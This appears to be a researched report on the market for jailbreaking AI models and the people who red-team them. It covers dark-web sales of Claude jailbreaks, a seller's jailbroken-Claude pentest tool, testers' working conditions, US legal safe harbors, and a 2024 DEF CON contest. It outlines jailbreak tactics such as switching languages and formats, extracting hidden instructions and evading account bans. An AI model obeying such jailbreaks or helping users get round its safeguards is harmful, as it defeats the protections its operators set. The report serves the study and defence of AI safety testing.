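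Group-IB, a cybersecurity company, reports that sellers on dark-web forums charge $50 to $200 a month, depending on the product, for jailbreaking services and similar tools. The market also follows new releases closely. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and ZeroFox's *Flash Report* says a Russian-speaking forum member was posting about it the next day. ZeroFox also saw offers of jailbreaks for other Claude models on a Telegram channel.

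A product offered for sale may not work. Much of the early material was "noisy, unverified, and often didn’t work", Stevens writes in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, though she thinks threat actors have since become more purposeful. Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection from online threats. They have access to forums that few other people read, but also a commercial reason to make the danger look large. They give no figures for how many customers paid.

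Maor (2026), in *Cato CTRL Insights*, describes a Russian-speaking seller called Trim who joined a Russian-language cybercrime forum on March 13, 2026. Trim's first post was a free tutorial on getting past the safety filters of Claude Opus. He claimed that his income depended on these methods and said that, as a newcomer, he wanted to earn the forum's trust. He also directed readers to a Telegram reseller who offered black-market access to Claude for $4.

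On June 21 he came back with a product, AI Pentest Checker, which ran partly on Claude Opus 4.8. It scanned a website for weaknesses and, according to Trim, produced a finished report in under ten minutes. He gave free access to the first 50 testers and looked for partners to help him make money from it.

Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, dates the tutorial to March 31. Maor twice gives an earlier date, but March 31 fits better with his remark that the product followed "nearly three months later". Trim moved quickly on either date. It is less clear whether he made any money. Although Maor calls the platform "commercially deployed", his account describes free trial keys and a search for partners, and mentions no paying customers. Maor also presents Trim as a blueprint for the whole criminal underground, but one seller and an encouraging response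 on a forum are little evidence for that.

Trim had no employer and didn't have to report his findings to anyone, so he could give his methods away to build a reputation or turn them into a product to earn an income. The product resembles a legitimate penetration tester's report, a tidy list of a website's weaknesses, but a penetration tester has the owner's permission to look for them.

### Compared with the hackers of the 1990s

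Much of this resembles what happened in computer security. Like the members of L0pht, BASI's founders went from a circle of hobbyists to a group that sells its services to companies. The four routes that Singh and colleagues found for hackers were all open to jailbreakers too, though people who successfully lead double lives leave little evidence of it. Trim's free tutorial and Pliny's free templates both showed strangers what their authors could do.

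The AI laboratories hired faster than Microsoft had. OpenAI was taking applications from outside testers within about a year of releasing ChatGPT. It had an advantage over Microsoft because, by 2023, people in computer security had already shown that paying outsiders to find flaws could work.

Newcomers still need less technical knowledge than hackers did. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) analyzed more than two million real conversations from general chatbots and jailbreaking communities, using measures such as vocabulary variety and how much the text could be compressed. Jailbreak attempts were not significantly more complex than ordinary chats, even in the jailbreaking communities. A tester may still spend hours finding one plain sentence that works.

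Ease of entry may matter less as the work changes. BT6 now advertises attacks on AI agents, networks and robots alongside jailbreaks, and OpenAI recruits cybersecurity specialists. People who only know how to jailbreak chatbots could be limited to lower-paid work.

The largest difference from computer security is who buys the work. Almost every company with a computer network had something for a security consultant to test, and could fix much of what the consultant found. Only a few laboratories train the leading AI models, and only they can retrain one after a jailbreak. Other companies build products on those models and need testers too, but they can mostly repair only their own software, filters and permissions. A tester who wants to work on the models themselves therefore has few possible clients, and risks losing one by quarreling over publication. Pliny, who had a large following and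 other contract work, was able to refuse Anthropic's terms. A contractor at an outsourcing firm who objected to a confidentiality clause would probably lose the job.

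## 2022 to 2026: the working conditions of people who attack models for pay

Confidentiality agreements can also stop testers from talking about the job itself, as happened earlier to content moderators, who remove violent and abusive posts from social media. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) worry that AI red-teaming is repeating that history, with poorly protected workers doing unpleasant work that the public knows little about. All four are researchers at Microsoft, but they used no internal information from the company. Their essay draws on their earlier studies and on research about moderators.

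### Pay, security and confidentiality

A tester's terms depend mostly on who does the hiring.

| Who | Pay | Security | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees of AI companies | A salary | A steady job, though they may be unable to refuse a task | Company norms or a nondisclosure agreement can keep them from raising concerns in public |
| Outside experts | By time spent on each project, in OpenAI's network | No promise of further work | A nondisclosure agreement, in OpenAI's network |
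| Workers at outsourcing firms | By the hour or by the task | Weaker legal protection and few routes to promotion | Speaking openly can cost them work |
| Crowdworkers | From about $15 an hour in Anthropic's 2022 experiment | None beyond the current task | Anthropic published the attacks they wrote |
| Volunteers | None | None | Not documented |

The only hourly figure here is four years old and comes from one project in the United States. It cannot be used to estimate wages at outsourcing firms, which are often overseas, as Gillespie and colleagues point out. Their essay also claims that companies compensate outside experts with prestige, job opportunities or free use of their models instead of money. That may be true of some arrangements, but OpenAI pays the members of its network.

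### What "interactional labor" means

Unlike a content moderator, who judges posts that other people wrote, a red-teamer has to get the model to write the harmful material before judging it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* calls this "interactional labor". The red-teamer plays an attacker, imagines what harm that attacker could do, provokes the model into producing it, records the result and starts again.

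Posing as a user can take research. One tester read white supremacist blogs to learn how people there talked, then brought that language back for the team to use on a model. Testers might also pose as someone who means no harm, such as a person with a history of eating disorders who wants dieting advice, to see whether the model gives an answer that would hurt that person.

According to *When Testing AI Tests Us*, taking part in something harmful can do more psychological damage than watching it. The paper explains this partly through moral injury, the guilt or shame that people feel after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. A red-teamer who succeeds by thinking like a racist or a child abuser may wonder what that success reveals about them. Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who had done such testing, wrote in the Boston Globe in January 2024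 that it takes "a deep emotional toll".

The supporting evidence comes from work that involves killing, which is very different from red-teaming, where nobody is killed and the worker knows that the other party is a machine. American veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than other veterans, even after researchers allowed for how much violence each group had seen. Slaughterhouse workers also have high rates of depression and anxiety.

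To answer that objection, the paper cites a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. Participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner whenever she made a mistake. They showed bodily signs of stress even though they knew she was not real, and they still showed some when she communicated only by text. This makes it plausible that a conversation with software can be upsetting. It is weaker evidence of lasting harm, because the experiment recorded reactions to the task and not people's health months later. Participants were also hurting the learner, which is different from asking a model to help produce racist propaganda.

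### What researchers have measured

Much of the direct evidence comes from a single project. Between June and August 2023, Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labeled data or red-teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22 (*AURA*, 2024). Nine of the survey respondents and seven of the interviewees did red-teaming. Only four of those respondents and one of those interviewees did no moderation or labeling, so the results cannot separate the effects of red-teaming from those of the other work.

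The red-teamers spent less time with harmful material than the other respondents, a median of 15 hours a week in daily stretches of an hour and a half. Among all respondents, about three-fifths spent 30 to 40 hours a week on it, and the median daily stretch was three and a half hours. Zhang and colleagues suggest that red-teaming was too new to have become a full-time job. Some testers expected that to change. One said the team's weekly testing sessions were always overbooked, and another was nervous about keeping up with the volume to come.

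Eight of the nine red-teamers (89 percent) had encountered hate speech and material about self-harm, compared with 78 percent of the whole sample. The difference amounts to one person, since seven of nine is 78 percent.

Survey respondents rated their sleep between "fair" and "good" on average, and rarely reported nightmares, flashbacks or intrusive thoughts. People who spent more hours a week with the material tended to sleep worse (a correlation of 0.36), and the correlation with uninterrupted hours was somewhat stronger (0.43). These results cover all 67 respondents, most of them moderators. The survey had no comparison group in other jobs and was done only once, so it cannot show that the material caused the poor sleep. It also recruited people who were still doing the work, so it would have missed anyone who had quit because of it.

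The evidence for moral injury comes from interviews and written comments rather than a rating scale. Zhang and colleagues concluded that people could feel worse about themselves the better they were at red-teaming. They then presented 11 problems from their research to 14 people in two workshops, and moral injury was among the three that participants agreed with least. The workshops were a poor test of the idea, though, because only one participant was an AI tester, and that person was a volunteer.

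All survey respondents had access to professional support such as therapy, and 72 percent had used it, but only five of the nine red-teamers had. Some saw no need for it, including one occasional red-teamer who was satisfied with walks and Tetris. Another told the interviewers that well-being sessions "are not for vendors", meaning people who worked for an outside supplier. The survey could easily have missed this lack of access because about four-fifths of its respondents were employees.

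*When Testing AI Tests Us* claims more than these results support. It relies on *AURA* and the Boston Globe article for its claim that red-teamers report nightmares and symptoms of PTSD. It also repeats a remark from *AURA*, in which a worker described "scarring" their brain for money. That worker answered the survey anonymously, and the published quotation does not identify them as a red-teamer. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-wrote both papers and the essay by Gillespie and colleagues, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

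Anthropic got better results when it measured the well-being of its crowdworkers in 2022. They felt positive about the task, but they had chosen their own topics and kept most conversations short. Someone who does this work for an evening may have a very different experience from someone who does it for 15 hours a week. Workers who hoped for more tasks also had a reason to sound content when the company asked.

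Skill and a choice of employers may not protect more successful testers from disturbing material. LiFO's retelling of Valen Tagliabue's Guardian interview ran under a headline that means "I see the worst that humanity has produced". One profile cannot show how common the experience is.

### Inside Chinese organizations

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) is based on interviews with 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. Ten worked at technology companies and the others at universities or government bodies. More than half had less than a year's experience, and only two were women.

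Some paid red-teamers worked from lists. At a social media company, one team checked a bot that wrote comments under users' posts. Each member was assigned a different set of keywords, and the team discussed only those keywords. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the bot would repeat any of them. Such a test can catch a banned word but will miss dangerous advice in ordinary language.

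Lists of prepared prompts can also make the work easier to bear. One tester in *AURA* liked using them because it was reassuring to think "I didn't come up with this". A company could keep that benefit by having one group write attacks and another run them, although the writers would then carry more of the burden.

Ren and colleagues asked whom the testing was supposed to protect and got vague, varied answers. One person mentioned people who readily believe false information, another mentioned teenagers, and a third mentioned only the customers of an online shop. An engineer at an e-commerce company said regulators were unlikely to single out the company as long as someone else was worse, so it would "aim to be the second least" compliant.

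Testing usually began after the software was finished, and sometimes just before release, when repairs were expensive and unwelcome. Two interviewees who worked for outside testing firms described pressure to lose to the "blue team", the engineers defending the system. One of them had broken into a weather-forecasting system and paused its sensors. Managers at first liked the fake disaster reports his team generated and thought they might be useful for advertising, but later became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The flaw was in the system's basic design, and the defenders could not fix it.

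Other findings did reach colleagues who could act on them. A tester of an app for trying on clothes and makeup said her team told colleagues where a problem was and how to fix it. Another wrote reports suggesting improvements to the departments concerned. Ren and colleagues did not count how many reports led to repairs, and Gillespie and colleagues say it is unclear how often this happens across the industry.

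Red-teamers often had little standing in these disputes. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. In another organization, the whole red team was four part-time interns. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support, and one interviewee said staff had to "take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". One company testing a therapy chatbot did arrange counselors, but they were for test users who showed signs of distress.

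One of the two women said managers had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women. Men who disliked the work got other assignments or left, she said, and managers thought women were less likely to quit. Her account is detailed, but it concerns one workplace, and a sample with two women cannot establish how common the practice is.

Some of these results probably do not apply elsewhere. For example, the government's list of sensitive terms reflects Chinese rules on speech. But Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues also found a narrow idea of harm when they interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of attack prompts (*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, 2026). When these practitioners thought about risk, they tended to leave out who the user was, the situation, and the kind of interaction. Their training also influenced whether they treated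 the job as open exploration or as sorting outputs into categories. The interviews concerned how people make and judge the data, so they add more evidence about unclear goals than about health or pay.

### Protections borrowed from other jobs

*When Testing AI Tests Us* takes its proposals from four occupations, each of which resembles one part of the testers' work.

Like red-teamers, actors pretend to be people they would not want to be, and some have had their characters' nightmares or mistaken a character's thoughts for their own. Theater teachers therefore recommend "de-roling", a routine for leaving the character behind, followed by a conversation about how the part felt. A red-teamer could similarly use a separate computer profile for attacks and close it at the end of a session.

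Therapists can become exhausted from hearing about suffering in case after case. Their managers can vary the cases each person takes, and a red-team leader could rotate topics in the same way. War photographers learn to treat disturbing pictures like radiation, limiting their exposure, and to watch for warning signs in themselves, such as drinking more or missing deadlines. Some news organizations have staff who can recognize distress in journalists and direct them to help. The paper suggests that AI companies employ current or former red-teamers part-time in a similar role.

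Content moderators cope by making images smaller, turning off the sound and talking to colleagues after seeing something especially bad. In one study, moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, as were those whose employers made mental health services available. Using the services was not significantly linked to lower distress, but the people who used them may have been in a worse state to begin with. Moderators in other studies feared that a counselor would report them to their employer, or that they would traumatize the counselor.

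The paper reports no trial of these measures with red-teamers. Some are simple enough to try anyway, such as rotating topics or giving people time to talk. Others would help only part of the workforce. For example, turning off the sound doesn't help people who work with text, as eight of the nine red-teamers in *AURA* did. Automation could reduce exposure, but it might leave people with the strangest and most disturbing cases.

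A more ambitious proposal is an organization for red-teamers across companies, modeled on SAG-AFTRA, the American union for film and television performers. Performers can qualify for its health plan by earning about $27,540 or working a little over 100 days, even across many employers. A similar body could bargain for recovery time and help contractors get insurance. It could also let testers from rival companies discuss how the work affects them, since their confidentiality agreements cover the flaws they find but may not cover such discussions. Such an organization would probably help uninsured contractors who move between projects more than a new computer profile would.

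AI companies accept that the work carries a risk. OpenAI recommends mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent in its published account of its outside testing. Anthropic consulted specialists in online safety when it designed protections for its crowdworkers. At the DEF CON convention in 2024, four red-teamers from Meta told the audience to "be kind to your red teams!" These statements of intent don't show whether a worker at an outsourcing firm gets the same support as an employee.

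It is also hard to know why people do not use the support they are offered. The organizers of the 2023 DEF CON contest had therapists on call and took it as a sign that the event had been safe when no one consulted them. Gillespie and colleagues reply that people who need help may not ask for it, because of stigma or because they do not recognize the problem. An employer that checks on workers more actively risks intruding on their privacy, and may create evidence that the workers could use against it in court.

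### Compared with penetration testers

Penetration testers also get paid to think like criminals, and Zhang and colleagues include ethical hackers among the people whose work can require a role that conflicts with their values. But what penetration testers find is usually less upsetting. A tester who gets into a server may find a list of passwords, while someone checking whether an attack on a chatbot has worked may have to read a detailed fantasy about abusing a child. None of these studies compared the two groups, so the difference in their health is only a reasonable guess.

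The comparison also depends on what the AI tester is looking for. Trying to make a shopping assistant reveal another customer's address is close to ordinary security work, as is much of what BT6 advertises. A chemist who tests for weapons advice must keep dangerous information secret but may not see anything gruesome. The warnings about "red-teamers" apply mainly to people who test for abuse, hatred, violence and self-harm. An employer could judge the risk better from a tester's topics and hours than from the job title.

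Bounty hunters in computer security also had insecure incomes, but content moderation is a better precedent for the disturbing material. Moderators sued their employers, and their lawyers could cite the American psychiatrists' diagnostic manual, which recognizes repeated exposure to traumatic material at work as a possible cause of PTSD. Most large platforms now offer psychological support and limit what moderators have to see, although many were slow to do so.

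Contract moderators often got less mental health support than employees did. One had to ask full-time colleagues for money to see her psychiatrist because her health insurance did not cover enough of the cost. AI companies that hire red-teamers through suppliers can avoid repeating this by requiring counseling and paid recovery time in their supplier contracts.

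## 2024 to 2026: legal protection for uninvited testing

Academics, journalists and hobbyists who test a chatbot on their own initiative usually don't have the company's permission, and the terms of service they accepted often forbid such testing.

### What an uninvited tester risks

The most likely penalty for uninvited testing is a ban. A jailbreak almost always breaks the AI company's usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with a model. The terms of service then allow the company to close the account or take legal action. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, which runs an image generator, suspended people most often.

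They described only one case in detail, to protect the other researchers' anonymity. The artist Reid Southen had shown that Midjourney's images could amount to plagiarism. Midjourney banned him, then banned two more accounts he opened to finish the work, and kept his subscription fees. It also warned users that if they knowingly infringed someone's rights and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You". A ban can also stop an academic's unrelated research if it depends on the same account.

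Two American laws add the risk of a lawsuit or prosecution. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, covers people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids getting around a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. Copyright covers software, so a researcher who breaks a lock to study a program can violate section 1201 without copying anything for sale. Violating section 1201 willfully and for private financial gain can be a crime.

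There is good evidence that AI companies have banned independent testers, but much less that they have sued them. Longpre and colleagues gave no example of such a lawsuit. The closest case was OpenAI's allegation, in response to a copyright suit by the New York Times, that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. A graduate student, who lacks a large newspaper's money for lawyers, might choose another topic rather than risk a similar allegation.

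### What security researchers had won by 2022

Many companies had promised not to sue security researchers. GitHub, for example, treats research that follows its bug bounty rules as authorized under both laws and gives it a limited exemption from its site policies. The Librarian of Congress, who grants exemptions from section 1201 every three years on the Copyright Office's advice, had also exempted good-faith security research. According to the Federal Register (2024), nobody opposed the renewal of that exemption in October 2024.

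In May 2022, the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). To qualify, researchers must access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw. They must also try to avoid harming anyone and use what they learn mainly to make that kind of product or its users safer, so finding flaws to extort the owner doesn't qualify.

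A separate part of the policy helps people who aren't researchers. Violating an access restriction in a website's terms of service is not enough by itself for a federal charge, and neither is embellishing a dating profile against the site's rules. The policy followed *Van Buren v. United States*, a Supreme Court ruling that narrowed the law. As The Federal Docket's *DOJ releases updated charging policy* (2022) explains, the court held that the ban on unauthorized access doesn't apply to people who are allowed to access data but do so for an improper purpose.

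The policy binds only federal prosecutors and has no effect on civil suits, as the Mondaq commentary *DOJ revises CFAA charging policy to provide clarity for cybersecurity research* points out. Its definition of research also fits AI poorly. If a chatbot rates job applicants with Black-sounding names lower than others, nobody has broken into anything, and fixing the chatbot would make it fairer but not necessarily more secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy lists discrimination, toxicity, inaccuracy and fake intimate images among the problems testers look for that existing protections may not cover.

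The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises on section 1201, suggested in 2024 that a biased output could itself be a "security flaw or vulnerability", but the Copyright Office declined to interpret its security exemption that way. The Justice Department's policy uses similar words, so a bias tester would be unwise to rely on that policy without further guidance.

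### The proposal of March 2024

Longpre and 22 co-authors, including Southen, published their proposal on March 5, 2024. They wanted AI companies to make two voluntary promises covering research into anything the companies' usage policies forbid, so that a test for racist answers would get the same protection as a test for stolen passwords. More than 350 people signed the accompanying open letter, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025).

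Under the first promise, a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue or threaten good-faith researchers who followed its rules for reporting flaws. It would treat their work as authorized under the CFAA, make no claim under the DMCA and waive any of its terms that forbade the research. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith. The proposal's most important condition was that the company could not be the sole judge of good faith. Meta and Anthropic had both reserved that right, so they could withdraw protection from a researcher who embarrassed them.

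A company that promises not to sue researchers can still suspend their accounts, so *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* also proposed a technical safe harbor. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts and would restore any it had suspended unfairly. One way to do this was to let universities or nonprofits decide who got access and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan had already acted as a go-between for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data.

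Another proposal was for researchers to register with the company in advance, saying who they were, which account they would use, what they planned to test and for how long. If the company's monitoring flagged the account, staff could check the form before suspending it. A suspended researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get an answer within a fixed time such as 30 days.

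In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the company had listed, avoid disrupting the service or harming its users, and report flaws promptly. They would also have to keep details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, if publishing them sooner would break the law or the agreement. Anyone who came across other people's private data would have to stop, report it and delete all copies.

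The authors also compared the policies of seven companies:

| Company | Protection for outside testers, early 2024 | Way to appeal a ban |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and "academic model safety research" | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only, with the company as judge of good faith | None found |
| Meta | Security research only, with the company as judge of good faith | None found |
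| Cohere | Permission for adversarial attacks if testers reported the results, but no explicit legal promise | None found |
| Google | Unclear, because the paper's text mentions a safe harbor and its table shows none | None found |
| Inflection | None found | Yes |
| Midjourney | None found | Yes |

OpenAI extended its legal protection for researchers to model safety research in January 2024, after reading a draft of the proposal. This shows that outside pressure could change a company's terms, although the limits of the new protection were vague. The authors emailed OpenAI to ask how its research exemptions worked and got no reply.

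Some companies already had researcher access programs, which gave selected applicants free credits, early access or deeper access to a model. Longpre and colleagues thought these were a poor substitute for general permission. Some applicants never heard back, and there was "a strong impression" that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. People who depended on a program might also avoid upsetting the company that ran it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk about the proposal, mentions the worry that researchers who break the rules could lose the chance of a future job at one of these companies, which is reasonable given how few laboratories there are to work for.

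The evidence for these effects is thin, because most of it came from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. They acknowledged that this left out anyone who had been too worried to start testing. That omission would make the problem look smaller than it is, but the people they talked to wanted better protection, which could have made it look larger.

### Could criminals claim the same protection?

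Someone who wanted instructions for a weapon could claim to be testing the model. A post for the Knight First Amendment Institute argued in response that legal protection would depend on what the person actually did, which a court could examine afterwards. Anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would get no protection.

That answers the objection about lawsuits well, since a court can take months to examine the facts. It works less well for bans, because a company has to decide quickly whether to stop someone who seems to be collecting dangerous information. By the time a court learns the truth, that person may have used the information.

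Registration would help the company decide, but it would disadvantage the people who most need protection. Under the paper's draft criteria, the company would check whether an account holder belonged to a recognized research institution, and it could suspend any unregistered account. A member of BASI with no employer would probably fail this check, which a professor would easily pass. Southen, whose bans are the paper's main example, is the only one of its 23 authors listed without an affiliation.

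The authors accepted that their proposal needed "more robust engagement with counterarguments" and saw a conflict between opening models to more people and protecting companies' trade secrets. In June 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) took the case to policymakers, pointing out that Congress already encouraged companies to protect security research but not AI safety research.

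### The Copyright Office's refusal

A separate campaign sought an exemption from section 1201. In 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for permission to break technical locks to study bias in generative AI. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, joined academic researchers and the Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group, in asking for a broader exemption that would cover research into AI "trustworthiness", including discrimination, copyright infringement and harmful outputs.

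Film and music interests objected that the proposed exemption was far too broad. The organizations that license DVD and Blu-ray encryption worried about disc players with AI features, and a lawyer for a group of copyright owners said the exemption could apply to "any computer under the sun". Opponents also argued that the researchers' real problem was the companies' terms of service, which the Copyright Office had no power to change.

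In its *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024), the U.S. Copyright Office accepted that the research was valuable and probably didn't infringe copyright. It still advised refusing the proposed exemption for AI security research, because section 1201 was not what was hindering the researchers. The Librarian of Congress followed that advice in October 2024. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the refusal was not a judgment on the research and that the matter "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

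The reasoning was more useful to testers than the result. The office examined the main techniques they had described and thought section 1201 probably didn't forbid them:

- Opening a new account after a ban. The tester logs in with a valid password, and most district courts have held that this is not circumvention. The office added that it was not approving the practice.
- Working around limits on how fast a user can send requests. Slowing down after an error message is closer to obeying the limit than to breaking it, and switching internet addresses did not appear to defeat an effective lock.
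- Using jailbreak prompts. Safety filters let through a nearly infinite variety of prompts, so they don't work like a lock that needs a key. The model also processes a jailbreak in the same way as any other prompt.

NTIA agreed with the Copyright Office about accounts and rate limits but disagreed about some jailbreaks. It thought that tricking a model into revealing its hidden instructions would count as circumvention, and it supported an exemption. The Copyright Office replied that an unnecessary exemption could do harm by leading people to conclude that similar research without one was illegal.

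The office was also unpersuaded by the evidence that section 1201 had deterred researchers. It noted that Southen had opened new accounts and completed his project, and that Midjourney had not threatened him with legal action under section 1201. It even quoted Longpre and colleagues' warning that legal protection doesn't prevent account suspensions as evidence that the law was not the main obstacle.

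AI testing differs most from older security testing in who controls the product. A security researcher can buy a router, take it apart at home and keep testing it after the manufacturer complains. A chatbot runs on the company's own computers, so the company can end the research by closing an account. The existing security exemption requires a lawfully acquired device or the operator's permission, and the Copyright Office said it would have "significant reservations" about extending it to servers that researchers had no right to use. It cited the risk of abuse and the cost of running a model for people the company had tried to block. Researchers can avoid depending on the company's servers by downloading an open model such as Llama, which is one reason so much independent testing used Meta's models.

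The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, whose analysis also presents the Hacking Policy Council's view, called the Copyright Office's reasoning "actually good news" because a tester who receives a threat under section 1201 can cite it in reply. The opinion is still weaker than an exemption, because the office based it on a thin record and a court could disagree. It also gives no protection under the CFAA, and none to someone who breaks real encryption to study bias.

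### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

HackerOne had offered its customers a standard safe harbor for security research since 2022. On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced a second one, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts it makes four promises, with a limit on where they apply:

- It treats good-faith AI research as authorized. This would undercut a claim that the tester had no permission to use the system.
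- It will not take legal action over that research.
- It grants a limited exemption from terms of service that would otherwise forbid the work.
- It will support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorized research.
- All of this applies only to AI systems that the company owns or controls. A shop that builds a chatbot on another company's model can't give permission on that company's behalf.

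HackerOne's guide for customers lists unintended outputs and safety bypasses among the things researchers may test, so a study of racist answers should qualify. The guide also recommends that protection begin before a researcher files a report, that a company not withdraw it later, and that neither side decide alone what good faith means. If they disagree, they should look to accepted practice in the field, but the guide doesn't name anyone who could settle the dispute.

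These terms closely resemble the legal half of the 2024 proposal. HackerOne's announcement and guide do not promise that a researcher can keep an account, appeal a suspension or get an account back. The limited exemption from terms of service might help, but people could easily disagree about what "limited" means. Adopting the safe harbor also doesn't expand the list of systems that a company allows people to test.

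It is not clear which companies have adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor. HackerOne named no adopters at the launch. The announcement lists Anthropic, General Motors and the US Defense Department among organizations that trust HackerOne, but customers haven't necessarily adopted the AI safe harbor. HackerOne turns on its security safe harbor by default for new programs, but customers must opt in to the AI version. Those that opt in get a badge on their program page, so testers can check companies one at a time.

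### Changes in companies' terms and in the law

Companies have changed their own rules more than legislators have changed the law, though unevenly. In February 2025, almost a year after the open letter, Stanford HAI found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes Anthropic's terms as of January 2026. Researchers had to look solely for a reportable vulnerability, do only what was needed to prove it, and tell no one else about it without notice from Anthropic. Anthropic said it supported their right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing.

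On March 25, 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty for abuse and safety problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). This gives testers somewhere to report them, but a bounty covers only what its rules allow, and some bounties require confidentiality.

The Justice Department said in 2024 that it was exploring protection under the CFAA for people who report AI flaws. HackerOne had asked for guidance on how the 2022 policy applied to AI, and its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the company had gone ahead with its own framework without receiving it. The next regular round of section 1201 exemptions is due in 2027. That may not be the right place to decide whether to protect AI testing, since NTIA and the Librarian agree that a process about locks on copyrighted works is "ill-suited" to settling policy on new technologies.

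None of this protects a tester from prosecutors in Britain or the European Union. Longpre and colleagues designed their proposal around American law and left other countries to future work. The provision they quote from the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to document their adversarial testing, including any done by outsiders, but it does not give outsiders permission to test.

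### An example: a test for racial bias

Suppose a sociologist at an American university asks a company's chatbot to score 2,000 pairs of job applications. The two applications in each pair are identical except that one has a name more common among Black Americans. The chatbot scores the applications with those names lower. The company notices the unusual traffic and bans her for breaking its usage policy. She opens a second account, finishes the study, reports the result to the company and publishes 90 days later.

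The Justice Department's policy makes a federal prosecution unlikely, but its protection for security researchers may not cover her, because racial bias may not count as a security flaw. She can rely more safely on the rule that breaking terms of service is not enough for a charge. Her second account is riskier than her first, because the policy still allows charges against people who were "not authorized at all" to use a computer, and the company could argue that the ban put her in that group.

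The security exemption from section 1201 probably doesn't cover her study, but she may not need it. Her questions were ordinary prompts and her second password was valid, so under the Copyright Office's reasoning she didn't bypass an access control. The company could still sue her for breach of contract, since neither the office nor the Justice Department can cancel the terms she accepted.

HackerOne's safe harbor would help protect a researcher testing a company's chatbot if the company had adopted it and listed the chatbot as open to testing. A company that adopts the safe harbor promises not to sue and to waive some of its terms. If the chatbot runs on another developer's model, that developer has made no such promise, but the company must support the researcher against a claim over authorized research.

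Only the technical safe harbor proposed in 2024 deals directly with account bans. If a company had adopted it, a researcher banned for uninvited testing could appeal and should get her account back, provided she had registered the study through her university. A hobbyist who ran the same test might not qualify.

All of these protections concern how she did the study more than what she published. But she could have lost any safe harbor that required notice first if she had published on the day of the ban without telling the company. By waiting, she keeps that protection, though she still needs a working account to check whether the company has fixed the problem.

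## August 2024: a DEF CON contest shows how model failures differ from software bugs

People who have permission to test a model still need to know what counts as a finding. Participants in the second Generative Red Team contest, held at DEF CON in August 2024, had permission to attack a model and could win prize money. The judges sent most of their reports back at the first stage of review, usually because the report showed only that the model could be made to give a bad answer, which everyone already knew. In computer security, by contrast, one working attack is normally enough to prove a bug.

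### The contest

The organizers opened the contest on August 9 by joking to a packed room that the hackers would fail to find any flaws. Participants tested OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's open model, together with WildGuard, a second model that screened out harmful requests and answers. They were given a model card, a document that describes a model's purpose and performance. According to *To Err is AI*, the organizers' paper on the contest, the card deliberately included claims that no model could meet, such as that the model would refuse at least 95 percent of toxic questions about members of minority groups.

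To earn a bounty, a participant had to show that the card was wrong or left out something important. Judges used AI Village's *Rubric* to consider whether the behavior called for a change to the card or the model, whether published tests already covered it, and whether the evidence was sound. Staff from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organization, acted as the vendor. Participants who disagreed with them could appeal to independent experts. The contest software recorded every prompt and answer, so nobody could submit only the failures.

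After half a day of judging, the organizers raised the bounty tenfold to $500 and added a $50 tier for single prompts that produced a violation. Jailbreaks were so easy to mass-produce that the organizers excluded them from the $50 tier by the end of the first day. A jailbreak could still earn $500 if it exposed a more general failure.

One participant, a security engineer, was frustrated when the judges rejected his single jailbreaks, and again when they stopped accepting single jailbreaks for the $50 tier. After several conversations with the judges, he learned to demonstrate systematic failures and earned $2,350.

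Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, won the grand prize for the best single submission. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, he recalls starting with a jailbreak that switched between languages and output formats. He then realized that his real target was the model card, which did not mention legal advice. So he asked OLMo to summarize laws he had made up, and it did. He submitted eight prompts with statistics on how often each one worked. The judges wanted 20, so he wrote 12 more. The organizers then added a warning about professional advice to the card.

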